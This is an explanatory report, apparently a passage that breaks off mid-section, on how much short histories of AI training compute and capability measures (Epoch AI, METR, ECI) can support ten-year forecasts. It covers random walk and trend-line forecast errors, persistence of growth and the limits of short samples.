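# Estimating long-run trends in AI compute and capability from short histories

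## The question, the data and the statistical terms

To extrapolate a trend, an analyst measures how fast a quantity has grown and assumes it will keep growing at about that rate. Forecasters of artificial intelligence rely heavily on this method because several of the quantities they follow, such as the computation used to train an AI system, have grown fast and fairly steadily. But most of the records cover only five to fifteen years, and the forecasts often extend ten years ahead. Economists have long faced a milder version of this problem with output, inflation and interest rates, and have worked out which features of a trend a short record can and cannot determine.

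Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The research group Epoch AI keeps the main public record of it. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page last updated on November 5, 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models (the largest of their day) has grown 5x a year since 2020. Epoch AI had earlier recommended "4-5x/year" as a summary of recent growth, based on data up to May 2024. The difference between those two rates becomes large over ten years. Growth of 4x a year multiplies compute by 4^10, or about 1.05 million, while 5x a year multiplies it by 5^10, or about 9.8 million, which is 9.3 times as much. Epoch AI also gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x a year for growth since 2020, and 6^10 is about 60 million, or 58 times 4^10.

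A few more years of data would not easily settle whether training compute grows 4x or 5x a year. Epoch AI projected both rates forward from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020 after a training run of about 3×10^23 operations. At 4x a year, the largest model of March 2023 would have taken 1×10^25 operations to train, and at 5x a year, 3×10^25. GPT-4 came out that month, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 2×10^25, which is between the two projections.

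### Growth in logarithms

Logarithms turn this kind of multiplicative growth into addition. Let y be the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so that one unit of y is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. Growth of 4x a year adds 0.602 to y every year, growth of 5x adds 0.699, and any constant growth rate makes y a straight line over time. The two rates differ by 0.097 orders of magnitude a year, or 0.97 after ten years, which is again a factor of 9.3.

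*Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions* (Müller and Watson, 2016) uses the same step for the US economy. The future log level equals today's log level plus average annual growth over the period times the number of years, so a range for average growth converts into a range for the level.

A line fitted to the raw numbers would also mostly follow the last one or two values, because the newest models' values are so much larger than the rest. In a series that grows 4x a year, the latest year's value is about three quarters of the sum of all the values so far.

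Analysts also take the logarithm of some measures of capability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses the logarithm of the time horizon because it follows a roughly straight line over time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI estimates by combining many benchmarks into a single scale, needs no logarithm because its scale is already linear, in arbitrary units. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched.

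### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

The drift of a series in logarithms is its average growth per year. A shock is the part of a year's change that the drift does not explain. For example, a company may build an unusually large cluster, or a big training run may slip into the next year. A long forecast depends heavily on what happens to the series after a shock.

The invented series below all have the same drift, 0.6 orders of magnitude (4.0x) a year, and the same shocks. Each follows y(t) = 0.6t + u(t), where u(t) is the distance from the trend line. That distance evolves as u(t) = ρu(t−1) + e(t), where e(t) is the year's shock. The columns differ only in ρ, the share of the previous year's distance that remains.

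| Year | Shock | Trend-stationary (ρ = 0) | Near-unit root (ρ = 0.9) | Random walk with drift (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | +0.1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 1.10 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| 3 | +0.5 | 2.30 | 2.29 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 2.40 | 2.84 | 2.90 |
| 5 | −0.1 | 2.90 | 3.30 | 3.40 |
| 6 | +0.1 | 3.70 | 3.97 | 4.10 |
| 16, if no more shocks come | – | 9.60 | 9.73 | 10.10 |

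A trend-stationary series returns to a fixed trend line after every shock. With ρ = 0 it returns within a year, so the series in that column grows by only 0.1 in year 4, just after the large positive shock of year 3. With ρ between 0 and 1 it returns more slowly. A random walk with drift grows by the drift plus a shock each year, and the effects of past shocks are permanent. The surplus from year 3 therefore remains in year 16, when the random walk is half an order of magnitude (a factor of about three) above the trend line. Statisticians say that a random walk has a unit root because the solution, or root, of the equation 1 − ρz = 0 is 1 when ρ = 1.

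With ρ = 0.9, a shock takes about six and a half years to fade by half, so a six-year record ends before the series has moved very far back toward trend. Through year 6, the last two columns differ by at most 0.13, about the size of an ordinary shock in this example. A near-unit root is persistence so close to permanent that one cannot distinguish the two from the sample. This is an example of weak identification, in which the data are almost equally likely under very different values of a parameter.

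What counts as "near" depends on the length of the record. To imitate US interest rates, Müller and Watson simulate 65 years of quarterly data in which 98% of a deviation remains from one quarter to the next. A deviation then has a half-life of under nine years, so the 65 years span several half-lives. A seven-year record of the same process would be shorter than one half-life.

Fast growth makes a random walk with drift harder to distinguish from a linear trend by eye, and apparently for neural networks too. *Dynamical Parameters* (2026) tested how well the internal states of neural networks for time series reveal which law generated a sequence. Random walks became harder to recognise as their drift increased, in all four of the networks compared by size of drift, and most of the added errors were classifications as a linear trend. The AI series have strong drift, so a plot of log compute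 that stays close to a straight line is weak evidence that future values will return to the line after departing from it.

The invented random walk also reproduces the opening problem. An analyst who saw only its first six years would divide 4.10 by 6 and report growth of 0.68 orders of magnitude a year, or 4.8x, when the true drift is 4.0x. Over ten more years, that error would compound to a factor of nearly seven, almost all of it due to a single year of unusually fast growth.

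### Five long-run parameters

A ten-year forecast requires five assumptions, one of which is the drift. The numbers below show how each can change a baseline of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, or 6.0 over the decade.

- Drift sets the slope. An extra 0.1 a year adds 1.0 after ten years.
- Persistence of growth is how long a change in the growth rate itself lasts, as distinct from a shock to the level. If growth picks up by 0.1 for one year the forecast rises by 0.1, and if the faster rate holds for the whole decade it rises by 1.0.
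- Curvature is a steady speeding up or slowing down. A growth rate that climbs by 0.02 every year adds 1.1.
- The frequency of breaks matters because a structural break is a lasting change in the drift or in another parameter at some date. If the drift halves after five years, the forecast loses 1.5.
- A ceiling stops growth altogether. One that lies three orders of magnitude above today's level cuts the forecast from 6.0 to less than 3.0.

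Economists can often ignore curvature. Müller and Watson assume that the growth rate has no fixed upward or downward trend, and find this plausible for US output, inflation and asset returns. Researchers can't take this for granted in AI, where the candidate curves that Epoch AI fitted to capability data range from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date.

Breaks are difficult simply because a short record contains few or none of them. In their simulations, Müller and Watson let breaks arrive on average once in ten years or once in 65. The chance of at least one break in the coming decade is 64% under the first assumption and 14% under the second, so a decade without a break would not be very surprising under either.

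A ceiling can have almost no effect on growth until the growing quantity gets close to it. On a logistic curve, the usual S-shaped model of growth that levels off, a quantity at a thousandth of its ceiling grows only 0.1% more slowly than it would with no ceiling. METR does not fit such a curve to its time horizons because, with only the early part of the curve available, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

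A forecaster has to give a range to account for these unknowns. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the future value with a stated probability, such as 90%, and its coverage is the share of cases in which it does. An interval that doesn't account for one of the five parameters can look precise but have poor coverage.

### The series and their spans

Three quantities describe how far a forecast extrapolates from its data. The span, T, is the number of years a series covers, regardless of how many data points it contains. The forecast horizon, h, is the number of years ahead the forecast looks. The horizon ratio is h/T, and a ratio above 1 means the forecast looks ahead more years than the data cover.

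Training compute has the longest record of any AI measure still being tracked. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* dates the current trend from 2010, around the start of the deep learning era. The database covers over 3,000 models, but many have no compute estimate. The figure of 5x a year in the opening case comes from a shorter period and includes only frontier language models since 2020.

METR's time horizons begin with models from 2019, and the latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), dates from November 20, 2026. The first version of the series covered 33 models, 17 of them at the frontier when they came out. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 models, none from before 2023, partly because some old models were no longer available and others would have needed different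 software around them. The measurements on the larger set therefore cover only about three years.

The ECI draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. The underlying method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), places the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark on one scale. The index at first left out models from before 2023 because their scores are sparse. For its study of acceleration, Epoch AI added a result for GPT-3.5, which extends the series back to March 2022.

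Algorithmic progress is the reduction in compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, due to better methods and data. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated its rate from about 231 models dating from 2012 to 2023. The economic data used for comparison are eight quarterly US series from 1947 to 2014 that Müller and Watson study, including output per person, inflation and productivity.

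| Series | Start | Span in years (T) | Rough number of points | Horizon ratio, ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, notable models | 2010 | 16 | hundreds | 0.6 |
| Training compute, frontier language models | 2020 | 7 | tens | 1.4 |
| METR time horizons, all versions joined | 2019 | 8 | about 40, half of them at the frontier | 1.3 |
| METR time horizons, version 1.1 only | 2023 | 3 | about 20 | 3.3 |
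| ECI, record-setting models | 2022 | 4.7 | tens | 2.1 |
| Algorithmic progress in language models | 2012 | 11 | 231 | 0.9 |
| US macroeconomic series | 1947 | 68 | about 270 quarters each | 0.15 |

The ratio for algorithmic progress makes a forecast seem better supported than it is, because those data stop in 2023. A forecast for 2036 extends 13 years past the end of the data, which gives a ratio of 1.2.

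Müller and Watson call a forecast long-run when "the horizon is long relative to the sample data", regardless of the number of calendar years. They test their method by forecasting 130 days of stock returns from 260 days of data, the same ratio as forecasting about 32 years from 65 years of data. By this ratio, a ten-year forecast from the full compute record is equivalent to forecasting US growth more than 40 years ahead. The equivalent is 85 years for the joined METR series and about 145 years for the ECI. The longest forecast Müller and Watson attempt is 75 years.

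Lengthening the span of a series improves a trend estimate more than adding points within the same span. In the invented random walk, the six yearly changes add up to the last value minus the first, so the drift estimate depends only on those two values and the length of the span. Monthly readings would supply 72 changes instead of six but give exactly the same estimate. Extra points do help if the series is trend-stationary with independent errors, but less than extra years do. Doubling the number of points within a given span cuts the error of the fitted slope by about 29%, while spreading the same number of points over twice the span halves it.

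AI data points are often not independent. Ho and colleagues had several models from some papers and kept at most three per paper in their main analysis, which removed about 50 more models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) reports that an attempt to forecast capability milestones from the public record failed without strong added assumptions. Too few systems had all the necessary measurements, the links between benchmarks were uncertain, and much of the record traced back to a few sources.

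In November 2026 Álvarez and Barry, in a report listed among Epoch AI's *Publications*, moved the ECI to a Bayesian model with better-justified uncertainty estimates. This puts comparisons between AI models on firmer ground, but it does not lengthen the series, which still goes back less than five years.

Epoch AI's estimate of compute growth is much less precise when it uses only recent data. With data from 2010 to May 2024, the 90% confidence interval for notable models was 3.7x to 4.6x a year. With only the data since February 2022, it was 1.5x to 11.8x. Compounded over ten years, the ends of the first interval differ by about one order of magnitude, and the ends of the second by about nine. Part of this difference arises because the shorter period also contains fewer models. Both intervals assume a constant growth rate throughout.

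## How far an estimated growth rate can be projected

Suppose a series has a constant but unknown drift. A forecaster estimates the drift from T years of data and projects it h years ahead. A short derivation gives the likely size of the error, first for shocks that last and then for shocks that fade.

### The error of a random walk forecast

Let y again be a quantity in orders of magnitude. With μ for the drift and e(t) for the year's shock, a random walk with drift is

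y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + e(t)

The shocks average zero, are independent of one another and have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of s. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is convenient here because the variances of independent errors add up.

1. The forecaster estimates the drift by the average yearly change, m = [y(T) − y(0)]/T, which depends only on the first and last points.
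2. Total growth over the record equals μT plus the sum of T shocks, so m misses μ by that sum divided by T. The sum has variance Ts², which gives m a variance of Ts²/T², or s²/T.
3. The forecast is y(T) + hm. The true value will be y(T) + hμ plus the sum of h new shocks. The forecast error is the difference, h(μ − m) plus the sum of the new shocks.
4. The error in the drift contributes a variance of h²s²/T, and the new shocks contribute hs². One comes only from past shocks and the other only from future shocks, so the two are independent and their variances add up.

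The variance of the forecast error is therefore

s²(h + h²/T)

The h²/T term is larger than the h term exactly when h is larger than T, so once the horizon ratio passes 1, uncertainty about the drift contributes more to the error variance than shocks after the forecast is made. Economists rarely forecast at ratios that high. A typical long-horizon forecast in Stock's *VAR, Error Correction and Pretest Forecasts at Long Horizons* (1996) might look four years ahead from twenty to forty years of data. At those ratios, the estimated drift accounts for only 9% to 17% of the error variance. For a ten-year forecast from the seven-year record of frontier language models, it accounts for 59%.

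The formula also implies that the forecast's standard error grows faster than the square root of the horizon h. The variance would grow in proportion to h if the forecaster knew the drift, but it eventually grows with the square of h when the drift has to be estimated, as Sampson (1991) pointed out in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*.

As an example, if the drift is 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, or about 4.5x, and s is 0.3, a typical shock doubles or halves the level. With a 16-year record, the standard error of the drift (the standard deviation of its estimate) is 0.3/√16, or 0.075 a year, which grows to 0.75 over a ten-year projection. Future shocks contribute 0.3 × √10, or 0.95, and the two together give a standard error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of 16. With a seven-year record, the drift contributes 1.13 and the total is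 1.5, a factor of 30. A longer record reduces only the drift's contribution, so the total cannot fall below 0.95.

The central forecast is growth of 6.5 orders of magnitude over the decade. A 90% prediction interval runs from 4.5 to 8.5 with the longer record and from 4.1 to 8.9 with the shorter one. These intervals assume that s is known, but the forecaster has to estimate it from the same few years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), who used the formula to forecast technology costs in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a correction that replaces the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails. The interval becomes 4.4 to 8.6 with 16 yearly changes and 3.6 to 9.4 with seven.

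The 6.5 is a median. Errors that are symmetric in logarithms are very lopsided in the original units, and with a standard error of 1.2 the average outcome is about 48 times the median. Forecasts of "expected" and median compute in 2036 could therefore differ by more than a factor of ten, even if both came from the same model.

All these figures scale with s, and 0.3 is only an assumption. Among the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied, those that improved faster also had larger yearly shocks. Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves to this relationship. At a drift of 0.65, one curve gives an s of 0.29 and the other gives 0.50. Both predictions go well beyond the evidence, because the fastest technology in the data, DNA sequencing, improved by only 0.36 orders of magnitude a year. If s were 0.5, every standard error above would be two thirds larger.

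### The error of a trend-line forecast

A trend-stationary series follows y(t) = a + bt + u(t). In the simplest case, the distances u(t) from the line a + bt are independent from year to year, with standard deviation s. The forecaster fits a line by ordinary least-squares regression and extends it.

The fitted line passes through the average point in the middle of the record, and its height there has variance s²/T. Its slope has a variance of about 12s²/T³, because the squared distances of T yearly points from the middle year add up to about T³/12. The forecast date lies h + T/2 years from the middle, so the error in the slope has that long to build up. The future year's own distance from the line adds a further s². Multiplied out, the variance of the forecast error is approximately

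s²(1 + 4/T + 12h/T² + 12h²/T³)

*Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models* (Clements and Hendry, 2000) gives this expression alongside the one for the random walk. The table compares the two expressions for a ten-year forecast, with s at 0.3 in both. The last row has the same span as the US macroeconomic series.

| Span in years (T) | Random walk: variance factor, h + h²/T | Random walk: share from estimated drift | Random walk: standard error | Trend line: variance factor | Trend line: standard error |
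|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43.3 | 77% | 2.0 | 60 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 24.3 | 59% | 1.5 | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 16.3 | 38% | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 68 | 11.5 | 13% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

With 16 years of data, the variance factors are about 16.3 and 2.0, so the trend line looks far more predictable, but with three years of data it has no advantage. Sampson shows that when the record has a fixed length, the variance of a trend-line forecast also eventually grows with the square of h. Clements and Hendry add that this resemblance between the two models disappears if the record lengthens along with the horizon, however slowly. AI forecasters can't lengthen their records when they choose a longer horizon, because they gain only one year of data each year.

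Comparing the factors alone is risky because s is the size of a single year's shock in the random walk but the typical distance from the line in the trend-stationary series. If those distances are independent, the yearly changes in the trend-stationary series have a standard deviation of √2 times s, because each change is the difference between two distances. A random walk has no fixed typical distance from a line, since the distance grows with the length of the record. For 16 yearly points, that distance is about 1.1 times the yearly shock, so the comparison in that row is roughly fair.

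### Straight lines through random walks

A high R², the usual evidence for a trend line, does not show which formula applies. R² is the share of the variation in a series that the line accounts for, and it can be high even when the series has no trend. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, regressed random walks with zero drift on time and found an R² of around 0.44, whatever the length of the sample. The usual tests for a trend were strongly biased towards finding one.

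When the drift is strong, R² is even less informative. With a drift of 0.65, an s of 0.3 and 16 years of data, a random walk and a trend-stationary series both have an expected R² of about 0.99. Almost all of the variation comes from the drift, which both models share, so R² hardly depends on whether shocks persist or fade.

Nelson and Kang also warn that subtracting a fitted trend line from a random walk leaves waves that look like cycles but are purely an artefact of the fitting. Two unrelated random walks treated this way will tend to appear correlated. An analyst who subtracts trend lines from training compute and from benchmark scores could therefore find matching "booms" and "slowdowns" even if the two series are unrelated.

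Much of the early work on this problem relied on simulation. *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis* (Phillips and Durlauf, 1988) developed a mathematical theory of how ordinary regression behaves when the assumed trend line is wrong. Clements and Hendry extend the analysis to forecasts, and distinguish how much the wrong model damages the forecast from how much it damages the stated uncertainty.

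Extending a fitted line when the series is actually a random walk adds little error to a ten-year forecast. With 16 years of data, the calculated variance factor is 21.6, compared with 16.3 for a random-walk forecast, so the standard error is only 15% larger. The mistake matters more for next year's forecast, where the line's variance is about three times as large because the line doesn't start from the latest value.

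The effect on the stated uncertainty is much worse. Clements and Hendry simulated random walks of 100 periods that grew by 2.5% a period with shocks of 5%, and fitted lines to them. The regressions' average standard error for the growth rate was 0.043 percentage points, but the estimates varied by 0.51 points, 12 times as much. The understatement grows with the square root of the number of periods, and is a factor of about four and a half for 16 yearly points.

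In the worked example, a forecaster fits a line to a 16-year random walk. The points typically lie about 0.33 from the line, so the forecaster reports a standard error of just under 0.5 for a projection ten years ahead. The true standard error is 1.4, so an interval meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time would contain it roughly 40% of the time.

The opposite mistake is to treat a series as a random walk when it returns to its trend line, which makes the interval almost three times too wide. The random walk formula is therefore not always the right choice, but it is safer for a forecaster who would rather have an interval that is too wide than one that is too narrow.

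Clements and Hendry tested the trend line and the random walk on UK national income from 1870 to 1993, with inconclusive results. The trend line's forecast intervals were generally too narrow and the random walk's too wide. The random walk gave better forecasts 25 and 50 years ahead, and the trend line gave better ones 75 and 100 years ahead. The data cover one country and allow very few independent long forecasts, so they are weak evidence about which model to prefer elsewhere.

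Canjels and Watson (1994), in *Estimating Deterministic Trends in the Presence of Serially Correlated Errors*, report that when a series follows a random walk, the two end points alone give the most precise estimate of the drift possible in large samples. The slope of a regression line through all the data has a variance 20% larger. But the regression line is more precise if shocks fade quickly enough. In one set of their calculations for 30 observations, the two methods were about equally efficient when 80% of a deviation survived from one period to the next, and the regression line was about twice as efficient when 50% survived.

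Persistence affects the width of the interval much more than it affects the choice of method. Canjels and Watson estimated postwar growth in output per person for 128 countries. Algeria's growth averaged 1.45% a year over 30 years, but the yearly rates had a standard deviation of 7.3%. The 95% interval for its trend growth ran from −1.2% to 4.1%, too wide to be confident that the trend was upward. The United Kingdom's interval was only 2.07% to 2.44%, because its growth was steadier and there was evidence that deviations from trend faded, with at most about two thirds of a deviation remaining after each year. Canjels and Watson calculated that this difference in persistence alone can make an interval five times narrower.

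### More data points or more years

The s²/T in step 2 depends on the number of years but not on the number of observations, so monthly readings added nothing in the invented random walk. The same problem occurs in finance, where share prices are available every day but the average return is still hard to measure. *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market* (Merton, 1980) showed that splitting a fixed period into more intervals does not make the estimated average return more precise.

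Merton's data covered 52 years of US share returns, which had a standard deviation of about 20% a year. Dividing by √52 gives a standard error of nearly three percentage points for the average return. Merton compared three models of the expected return above the interest rate, which gave averages of 8.3%, 10.4% and 12.0% a year. These differences would matter a great deal to an investor, but Merton thought the return data were unlikely to rule out any of the models.

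Frequent observations do improve the estimate of s. Merton calculated that, if returns have a constant variance, an estimate of that variance from yearly data has a standard deviation about 19 times as large as one from daily data. Each observation adds evidence about how much a series fluctuates, whereas upward and downward movements within the record cancel out of the total growth. A forecaster could therefore use more frequent data on AI to estimate fairly accurately how wide the interval should be, but the extra data would not make it narrower.

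Averaging over many models released in the same year reduces the noise in the estimate of where the field stood that year. But it does not remove the effect of a chip shortage or a surge of investment, which affects most developers at once. These shared shocks are the ones that accumulate in a random walk.

More frequent data also do little to show whether shocks last. Perron and Shiller (1984), in *Testing the Random Walk Hypothesis*, calculated the power of several tests, the chance that a test detects a return to the average when there is one. They held the span fixed and varied the number of observations. For two of the three tests, power depended more on the span than on the number of observations over a substantial range of cases. For the third, which counts runs of rises and falls, power dropped rapidly once observations became too frequent. Stock was generally pessimistic about testing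 for persistence before forecasting, and argued that even efficient tests might not overcome the uncertainty about persistence in long-horizon forecasts.

Solving the formula for the number of years shows how long a record must be to distinguish two growth rates. With s at 0.3, the record would have to cover about 38 years for the gap between 4x and 5x annual growth to equal two standard errors of the drift.

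### Predicting dates instead of levels

Many people who use AI forecasts want to know when a quantity will pass some threshold, and don't much care about its exact level in ten years. If the quantity grows fast, that date is fairly predictable even when its level is very uncertain. For example, if a series grows by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, an error of 1.2 orders of magnitude in its level shifts the date by less than two years.

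For a continuous random walk with known drift, probability theory gives the exact distribution of the first time the series crosses a threshold. If the threshold lies a orders of magnitude above today's level, then

mean time = a/μ, and standard deviation = s√a/μ^1.5

The second formula can be read as the standard deviation of the accumulated shocks after a/μ years, s√(a/μ), divided by the drift to convert that distance into time.

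For a threshold two orders of magnitude away, such as a training run a hundred times the size of today's largest, a drift of 0.65 and an s of 0.3 give a mean crossing time of 3.1 years with a standard deviation of 0.8 years. The 90% interval runs from 1.9 to 4.6 years, which is narrow enough for many plans.

The larger the shocks are relative to the drift, the less certain the date at which a trend will reach a given level. In the AI example, a typical shock equals less than half a year of growth, and the date of reaching a level expected in ten years has a standard deviation of 1.5 years. In Algeria's case, a typical shock equalled five years of growth, and the standard deviation would have been about 16 years if output had followed a random walk with those numbers.

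This calculation leaves out the uncertainty about the drift. An approximate way to include it is to divide the standard error of the level at the expected crossing date by the drift. The table does this for a near threshold and two distant ones.

| Growth needed, orders of magnitude | Expected years to crossing | Standard deviation, drift known | With drift from 16 years of data | With drift from 7 years of data |
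|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 6.5 | 10 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 13 | 20 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

With only seven years of data, uncertainty about the drift hardly matters for the near threshold, but it roughly doubles the standard deviation for the threshold 20 years away. The errors also become lopsided, because a low drift delays the crossing more than an equally likely high drift advances it. A 90% interval for the drift runs from 0.46 to 0.84. The series would take 28 years to grow by 13 orders of magnitude at the lower rate and 15.5 years at the higher rate, so the crossing could come eight years later than expected but only four and a half years earlier.

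Forecasting a date also requires knowing the threshold, such as the level of compute at which an ability will appear. If that level is uncertain by one order of magnitude in either direction, the date is uncertain by another year and a half each way.

More seriously, every figure in the table assumes constant drift. If the growth rate halved tomorrow and stayed there, the near threshold would be 6.2 years away instead of 3.1, and the farthest would be 40 years away instead of 20.

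## Why the persistence of growth cannot be measured in a short sample

When growth speeds up or slows down, a forecaster has to judge how much of the change will remain in ten years. The persistence of growth affects both the central forecast and the width of the forecast interval, while whether shocks to the level last mainly affects the width.

Suppose training compute has grown by an average of 0.65 orders of magnitude a year over 16 years but is now growing by 0.75. The forecast growth over the next ten years is 7.5 orders of magnitude if the faster rate lasts and 6.5 if growth immediately returns to its average.

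### How quickly unusual growth fades

Let g(t) be the underlying growth rate in year t, leaving aside one-year noise for the moment, and let μ be its long-run average. A simple model is

g(t) − μ = ρ[g(t−1) − μ] + w(t)

where w(t) is a shock to growth. Econometricians often write ρ as 1 − c/T, where T is again the span of the record. This is the local-to-unity model, which Phillips, Chan and Wei and others developed in the 1980s. The number c expresses how much of a deviation disappears over the length of the record. If c is 0 the deviation is permanent, if c is 1 about 37% of it is left after T years, and if c is 5 less than 1% is left.

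After h years the remaining share is about exp(−ch/T), so it depends only on c and the horizon ratio h/T. The table shows a ten-year forecast from 16 years of data, for which the ratio is 0.625. It uses a variant of the model, with ρ = exp(−c/T), that makes the formula exact.

| c | Yearly coefficient (ρ) | Half-life in years | Unusual growth left after 1 year | Left after 10 years | Ten-year forecast, orders of magnitude |
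|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | none | 100% | 100% | 7.5 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 11 | 94% | 54% | 7.2 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 2.2 | 73% | 4% | 6.8 |

The three cases are hard to tell apart from one year to the next because their forecasts for next year's growth range from 0.72 to 0.75, while an ordinary shock to the level in the earlier examples was 0.3.

### Why c stays uncertain in large samples

In ordinary statistical theory, ρ is a fixed number. If it is 0.94, a long enough record will contain many half-lives, and the estimate will settle on 0.94. In the local-to-unity model, ρ instead moves towards 1 as T grows, so every record contains the same number of half-lives. The error in the estimate of ρ still shrinks in proportion to 1/T, but c equals T(1 − ρ), so the error in the estimate of c does not shrink. However large T becomes, the record is a single stretch of a wandering path, which is not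 enough to determine c.

The model's assumption that growth becomes more persistent as the record lengthens is a mathematical device, not a description of real growth. It is meant for records that are short relative to the half-life, where ordinary theory overstates the precision of estimates. In practice, extra years help because they raise c, and a larger c is easier to distinguish from zero. If unusual growth has a half-life of ten years, c is 0.5 for a seven-year record, 1.1 for a 16-year record and 4.7 for the 68 years of US macroeconomic data.

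More frequent data don't help either, at least in large samples, as Stock (1991) argues in *Confidence intervals for the largest autoregressive root in U.S. macroeconomic time series*. With quarterly data over T years, the coefficient is 1 − c/(4T), which compounds over four quarters to about 1 − c/T, the annual coefficient. The interval for c is therefore the same as with annual data.

Stock builds a confidence interval for c from the Dickey–Fuller statistic, which measures how strongly a series tends to return to its mean or trend. For each candidate value of c, he uses simulations to find which values of the statistic would be unusual. The interval contains every c for which the observed value would not be unusual. The usual interval of two standard errors either side of an estimate does not work here, because the distribution of the estimate is lopsided and changes shape with c.

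Stock applied this to the levels of 14 annual US series ending in 1970. For real national product, with 62 years of data, the 90% interval for ρ ran from 0.60 to 1.04. At the lower end, half of a shock disappears in about 16 months, while at the upper end shocks grow. For consumer prices, with 111 years of data, the interval was narrower, from 0.90 to 1.04, but at 0.90 half of a shock still disappears in under seven years.

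Some results also depended on how many past changes the regression included. With three past changes, unemployment was the only series whose interval lay entirely below 1 (0.58 to 0.95), but with five the interval was 0.72 to 1.04. The interval for the bond yield lay entirely above 1, which would imply that departures from trend keep growing.

The same mathematics applies when the series is a growth rate. If the true c is 5 and the series has a constant mean, a typical 90% interval for c runs from −2.4 to 13.6. At a horizon ratio of 0.625, almost none of today's unusual growth remains after ten years if c is at the upper end, and it more than quadruples if c is at the lower end. The interval is therefore compatible with nearly any view of the next decade, including acceleration.

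Even this interval relies on a large-sample approximation. In Stock's simulations with 100 observations, the nominal 90% intervals based on the Dickey–Fuller statistic contained the true value 82% to 91% of the time, and intervals computed from 16 yearly observations are unlikely to be as accurate. In *Confidence intervals for autoregressive coefficients near one*, Elliott and Stock (2001) recommend an interval based on a different test, which is accurate in large samples and easy to compute.

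The 1991 method has a more basic problem. According to *On Confidence Intervals for Autoregressive Roots and Predictive Regression*, the method's intervals are valid when ρ is close to 1, but their coverage falls toward zero as the sample grows if ρ is a fixed number below 1. A forecaster therefore has to know that growth is quite persistent before trusting the interval, although establishing that is a large part of the interval's purpose.

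### Why estimates of persistence are too low

Ordinary regression underestimates ρ on average. The forecaster does not know the long-run average and has to use the average of the record instead, and deviations from the record's average always sum to zero. Even a series that drifts away permanently will therefore be above that average in part of the record and below it in the rest, so it will appear to return to it.

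A standard approximation is that the regression underestimates ρ by (1 + 3ρ)/T on average, where T is the number of years in the record. If ρ is 0.94 and the record has 16 years, the shortfall is 0.24, so the average estimate is about 0.70. At that value, the half-life of unusual growth appears to be two years instead of 11. A forecaster who relied on this estimate would expect only 3% of a recent speed-up to remain after ten years, when 54% should remain.

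Stock corrects for this by choosing the value of c for which the observed statistic would be the median outcome. The corrected estimate is about as likely to be too high as too low. In one example with 100 observations, the corrected estimate of ρ is 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.72 to 1.01, which is as wide as it was before the correction.

### When the growth rate is a random walk

If c is 0, the growth rate is itself a random walk and has no long-run average to return to. A shock to growth next year then raises the level in every one of the h years of the forecast, a shock in the following year raises it in h − 1 of them, and so on:

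y(T+h) = y(T) + hg(T) + hw(T+1) + (h−1)w(T+2) + … + w(T+h)

If q is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks to growth, these shocks contribute a variance of

q²[h² + (h−1)² + … + 1] = q² × h(h+1)(2h+1)/6

The factor multiplying q² is 1 for a one-year forecast, 55 for five years and 385 for ten. For ordinary shocks to the level, the factors are 1, 5 and 10.

If q is 0.05 orders of magnitude, a typical shock changes annual growth from 4.5x to about 4x or 5x. Over ten years, these shocks contribute 0.05 × √385 = 0.98 to the standard error, while ordinary level shocks of 0.3 contribute 0.95, although they are six times as large. But in a one-year forecast, shocks to growth would account for less than 3% of the error variance. A model that omits them can therefore forecast well each year and still leave out about half of the variance that future shocks will add over a decade.

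If shocks to growth fade, they contribute less. The factor of 385 drops to about 258 when c is 1 and about 82 when c is 5, which reduces the contribution from 0.98 to 0.80 and 0.45, respectively. The width of the interval therefore depends on both c and q, and both are difficult to estimate.

### Why the estimated variation in growth is often zero

Actual records also contain one-year noise. Measured growth is then the underlying rate plus the noise, and the underlying rate follows a random walk:

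measured growth(t) = β(t) + u(t), and β(t) = β(t−1) + w(t)

The noise u(t) comes from ordinary shocks to the level, and the forecaster wants to know q, the size of w(t). The usual way to estimate q is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. In short samples, the estimate is often exactly zero even when growth wanders. Econometricians call this the pile-up problem.

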